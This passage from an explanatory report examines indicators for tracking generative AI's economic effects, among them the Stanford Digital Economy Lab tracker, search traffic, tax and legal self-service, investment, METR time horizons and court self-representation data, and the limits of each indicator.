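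2. They fit a straight-line trend to each indicator up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model lets an unusually high or low value carry over into later periods.
3. They use this model to simulate many alternative histories and fit a new trend to each one. This allows for the chance that the original trend is wrong.
4. They simulate what would happen after 2019 if the indicator stayed at its 2010 trend level, apart from random swings.
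5. They compare the indicator's average over the past year with the simulated averages. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, and one from the 80th to the 95th is mild. A value at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

The fourth step makes the strong readings weaker evidence than they sound. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 percentage points every year since 1997, with random swings that have a standard deviation of 2 points. By 2026, the trend alone would put it 4.8 points above its 2010 level. The threshold for strong evidence is about 3.3 points above that level (1.645 × 2), so the share would pass it even though its trend hasn't changed.

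The Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose this method so that a persisting trend would count as evidence. But both strong indicators have continued upward trends that began long before ChatGPT, and they resemble the two that Nordhaus had already found rising. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI has sped anything up should instead compare each indicator with its extrapolated trend.

With twelve indicators, some mild or strong readings could also be due to chance. If every indicator were still at its 2010 level apart from random swings, each would have a 20 per cent chance of a mild or strong reading, so we would expect two or three such readings. Six is more than that, but several of the six indicators measure related things, such as software and computer equipment.

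### What the tracker would show if the gains were free

The tracker could not clearly distinguish between large gains from free services and a wave of investment that hasn't paid off. In the scenario of abundant free services, GDP and paid hours stay the same, so the output and productivity indicators would stay neutral. But free chatbots run in data centres, so the indicators for computer equipment, software and electricity generation would probably rise.

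That is close to the pattern in July 2026. The same pattern would appear if AI companies had built too many data centres or if businesses were still learning to use AI.

The economists plan to fill this gap with GDP-B, but their grading method won't work for it. The method needs data from before 2020, and no surveys of generative AI's value go back that far. One alternative is to track the yearly rise in consumer surplus as a share of GDP.

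### Traces of self-service in market data

Self-service shows up as lost sales, so forecasters can watch businesses whose services chatbots could replace.

Tax preparation is the clearest case because tax authorities know how many people file and how many use a paid preparer. Most of the evidence is published once a year, after the filing season. Sales of tax preparation services also depend on tax law, and ordinary tax software had already replaced many preparers before chatbots.

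**Tutoring** is harder to track because many tutors work for themselves and families may pay them in cash. Tutoring companies' revenue covers only part of the market, and that revenue also depends on the number of school-age children, exam rules and whether schools fund tutoring.

**Travel booking** revenue rises and falls with travel itself, and a drop in it doesn't necessarily mean households are saving money. If a chatbot sends a traveller directly to a hotel, the booking site loses its commission, but the traveller may pay the same price for the room.

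**Search and question sites** give the quickest signal. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) followed 45,386 American households on home computers from October 2024 to July 2025. After a household began using ChatGPT, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly, then fell. By 20 to 30 weeks after adoption, the drop relative to households that adopted later was about 39 per cent of the earlier average.

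Visits to websites could fall even if people ask as many questions as before. In the same data, 31.1 per cent of Google queries were followed by a visit to another website, compared with only 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions. Suppose someone makes 100 Google searches a month, which lead to about 31 visits. If ChatGPT sessions replace 39 of those searches, the remaining 61 lead to about 19 visits and the ChatGPT sessions to about two, so total visits fall by about a third.

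This example assumes that one session replaces one search, and the 39 per cent figure may not be entirely due to ChatGPT because households chose when to adopt it. Shi and colleagues also studied what happened after OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts on 5 February 2025, a date households did not choose. Among existing users, conventional searches showed no detectable change overall but fell by 36 per cent in households that had searched relatively little before.

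Blank and colleagues summarise several related studies. Views fell more for Wikipedia articles that resembled chatbot answers than for other articles, and activity dropped on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. People who adopted chatbots made fewer Google searches for information but not fewer searches for a particular website, so AI is a more likely cause of the drop than a general loss of interest in Google.

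Changes in search traffic mostly reflect people switching between free services. Search companies lose advertising revenue when traffic falls, but households weren't paying for the searches, so lower traffic is not evidence that household spending has fallen.

### Hours, interest rates and the AI build-out

**Total hours worked**, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes monthly, would fall if AI replaced paid work on a large scale. Better leisure or easier chores would change the total only if people chose to do more or less paid work as a result. Recessions, immigration and an ageing population also affect it.

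Employment among younger workers might give an earlier warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks employment at 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since ChatGPT's release, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8 per cent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0 per cent a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, it has grown by 1.1 per cent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 per cent in the least exposed. The youngest group made up only 7.4 per cent of these workers, so even a large change in their employment barely affects total hours. Other research attributes the pattern partly to remote work or finds that it began before ChatGPT.

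**Real interest rates** reflect what investors expect and change daily. In the simplest textbook model, the real rate rises by one percentage point for every extra point of expected growth in consumption per person. If investors were certain that growth would jump from 2 to 15 per cent for a decade, ten-year real rates should rise by about 13 points. The mild reading in the tracker is far below that. Government borrowing, central banks and worries about inflation also move rates. Free services would have little effect on rates, because people who expect better entertainment but no extra income have little reason to save less.

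**AI investment** shows how much demand companies expect. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), recommends combining three measures. Monthly figures for data centre construction come earliest, since companies put up the building before filling it with computers. Quarterly investment in computers captures most of the value, but includes ordinary office machines. Capital spending by the largest technology companies, also quarterly, covers both buildings and computers, but includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out some leased data centres.

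Free use of AI raises investment because it needs computing power, but that investment reflects what companies hope to earn rather than what users gain. It would also rise in a bubble. Electricity generation has the same limits, and it also depends on the weather, factories and electric cars.

Soto and colleagues also compare productivity growth in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, but the gap hasn't changed much over time. A widening gap would be early evidence that AI is raising productivity at work, though it wouldn't reflect gains at home.

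### The length of task AI can do, and its share of AI research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long a human expert needs for them. A model that finishes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the eight-hour tasks and few week-long ones has a time horizon of eight hours. According to Soto and colleagues, the horizon has been doubling every several months.

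A longer METR time horizon can signal future economic effects, but it is a poor guide to their size. METR's tasks come from software and machine learning. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in an October 2026 test of complex legal work. Businesses also have to pay for the computing and fit AI into their existing systems.

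Time horizons are even less useful for forecasting household gains. Current models can already handle chores that take a person less than an hour, such as planning a week's meals. The gains from better models depend more on whether people trust AI with their accounts and whether robots can do the physical work.

The share of AI research done by AI matters because automating that research could speed up progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes two feedback loops. Better technology in one area of research makes research in other areas more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. If the loops are strong enough, growth keeps accelerating.

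The share of code that AI writes can exaggerate how close AI is to automating research. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of a research team's time, and AI writes 90 per cent of the code instantly. The team saves 36 per cent of its time and works about 1.6 times as fast. If AI did 90 per cent of all the team's work instantly, the team would work ten times as fast. Forecasters therefore need to know the share of all research work that AI does, and preferably have a direct measure of how much faster research is going. AI companies are the main source of such figures, but they choose when to publish them and how to define them, and may want to impress investors.

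Another problem with counting automated tasks is that the result depends on which year's tasks are on the list, as Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of the tasks that people did in 1800, but people now do other things.

### How the indicators compare

The table also includes willingness-to-accept surveys and the planned AI questions in the American Time Use Survey, which measure unpaid gains more directly.

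| Indicator | What it detects | How fast it reports | Would unpaid gains move it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford tracker | Growth that depends on machines, not labour | Monthly, though some of its data are annual | Only indirectly, until GDP-B is included | Trends older than generative AI |
| Sales of tax, tutoring and travel services | Households replacing paid services | Quarterly or yearly | Yes, self-service lowers them | Prices, laws, demand, older software |
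| Search and question-site traffic | People taking questions to AI | Daily or monthly, from private firms | Yes, it would fall | AI summaries in search results, phone apps |
| Total hours worked | AI replacing paid work | Monthly | Only if people change their paid hours | Recessions, ageing, immigration |
| Real interest rates | Investors expecting fast growth | Daily | Very little | Government borrowing, inflation risk |
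| AI investment | Companies expecting demand for AI | Monthly or quarterly | Yes, free use needs computing | Over-optimism, spending unrelated to AI |
| Electricity generation | Growth in computing and industry | Monthly | Slightly | Weather, factories, electric cars |
| Time horizon of AI tasks | What AI could do in software | When METR tests new models | No | The choice of tasks |
| AI's share of AI research | Possible acceleration in AI progress | Irregularly | No | Companies' definitions and publicity |
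| Willingness-to-accept surveys | What AI is worth to users | Every four to eight months so far | Yes, directly | A few extreme answers |
| Time diaries with AI questions | Less time spent on chores | Mid-2028 at the earliest | Yes, if people save time | Other differences between users and non-users |

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal don't expect any single indicator to have a sharp threshold at which AI becomes transformative. The most useful combination for tracking unpaid gains is sales of a service, a count of how often people get that job done, and a measure of AI use.

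### Reading several indicators together

Suppose a town's tax preparers sell $1.5 million of services one year and $1.2 million the next. The drop could have at least three causes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 if people switch to self-service | Year 2 if fewer people need to file | Year 2 if preparers cut prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns filed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Done by a paid preparer | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
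| Done at home | 5,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Average fee | $300 | $300 | $300 | $240 |
| Preparers' sales | $1.5m | $1.2m | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| Filers using AI | 500 | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |

Sales are the same in all three cases, so a forecaster needs the other rows to tell them apart. Falling sales with a stable number of tax returns and rising AI use suggest self-service. Falling sales with fewer returns suggest weaker demand, perhaps because a new law exempts 1,000 people from filing.

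The number of tax returns done at home shows whether anyone switched from paid preparers to doing their own. AI use alone would not show this, because people who had always done their own returns could start using chatbots in the same year that preparers cut their prices.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share of US federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding cases brought by prisoners, rose from a long-run average of 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study can't prove AI caused the increase.

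Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out other causes by comparing these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. A change in fees or record-keeping should affect both in the same way. Relative to prisoners' petitions, self-representation rose by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. Adjusting for earlier trends reduces the 2025 figure to 5.7. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which makes tests of legal AI, but their court results don't use those tests.

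About 90 per cent of prisoners already represented themselves, so their share had little room to rise. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using odds instead of percentages, and still found an increase. The increase was larger in cases where people have to write their own complaint. In civil rights cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26 to 38 per cent. The share did not rise in California's small claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form. This pattern fits AI better than a general fall in demand for lawyers.

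Yet price-adjusted household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. A simplified version of Zhang and colleagues' model shows why. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 60 per cent of the time, while people who represent themselves do $1,000 worth of work and win 20 per cent of the time. People with claims worth less than $5,000 don't sue, those with claims from $5,000 to $10,000 represent themselves, and those with larger claims hire a lawyer.

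If AI halves the work, people represent themselves for claims from $2,500 to $11,250. If claims are spread evenly across this range, two-thirds of the new self-represented cases come from people who would otherwise not have sued, and a third from people who would have hired a lawyer. The rise in self-representation is therefore much larger than the number of clients lawyers lose.

Events unrelated to AI can distort court figures. In the 2020 fiscal year, lawsuits over 3M's earplugs in one Florida district made up 90 per cent of all non-prisoner self-represented cases, so Zhang and colleagues excluded that district.

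More self-service also doesn't guarantee much benefit. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says people without a lawyer still very rarely win. The people they sue may hire lawyers to respond, so these lawsuits could even raise law firms' sales.
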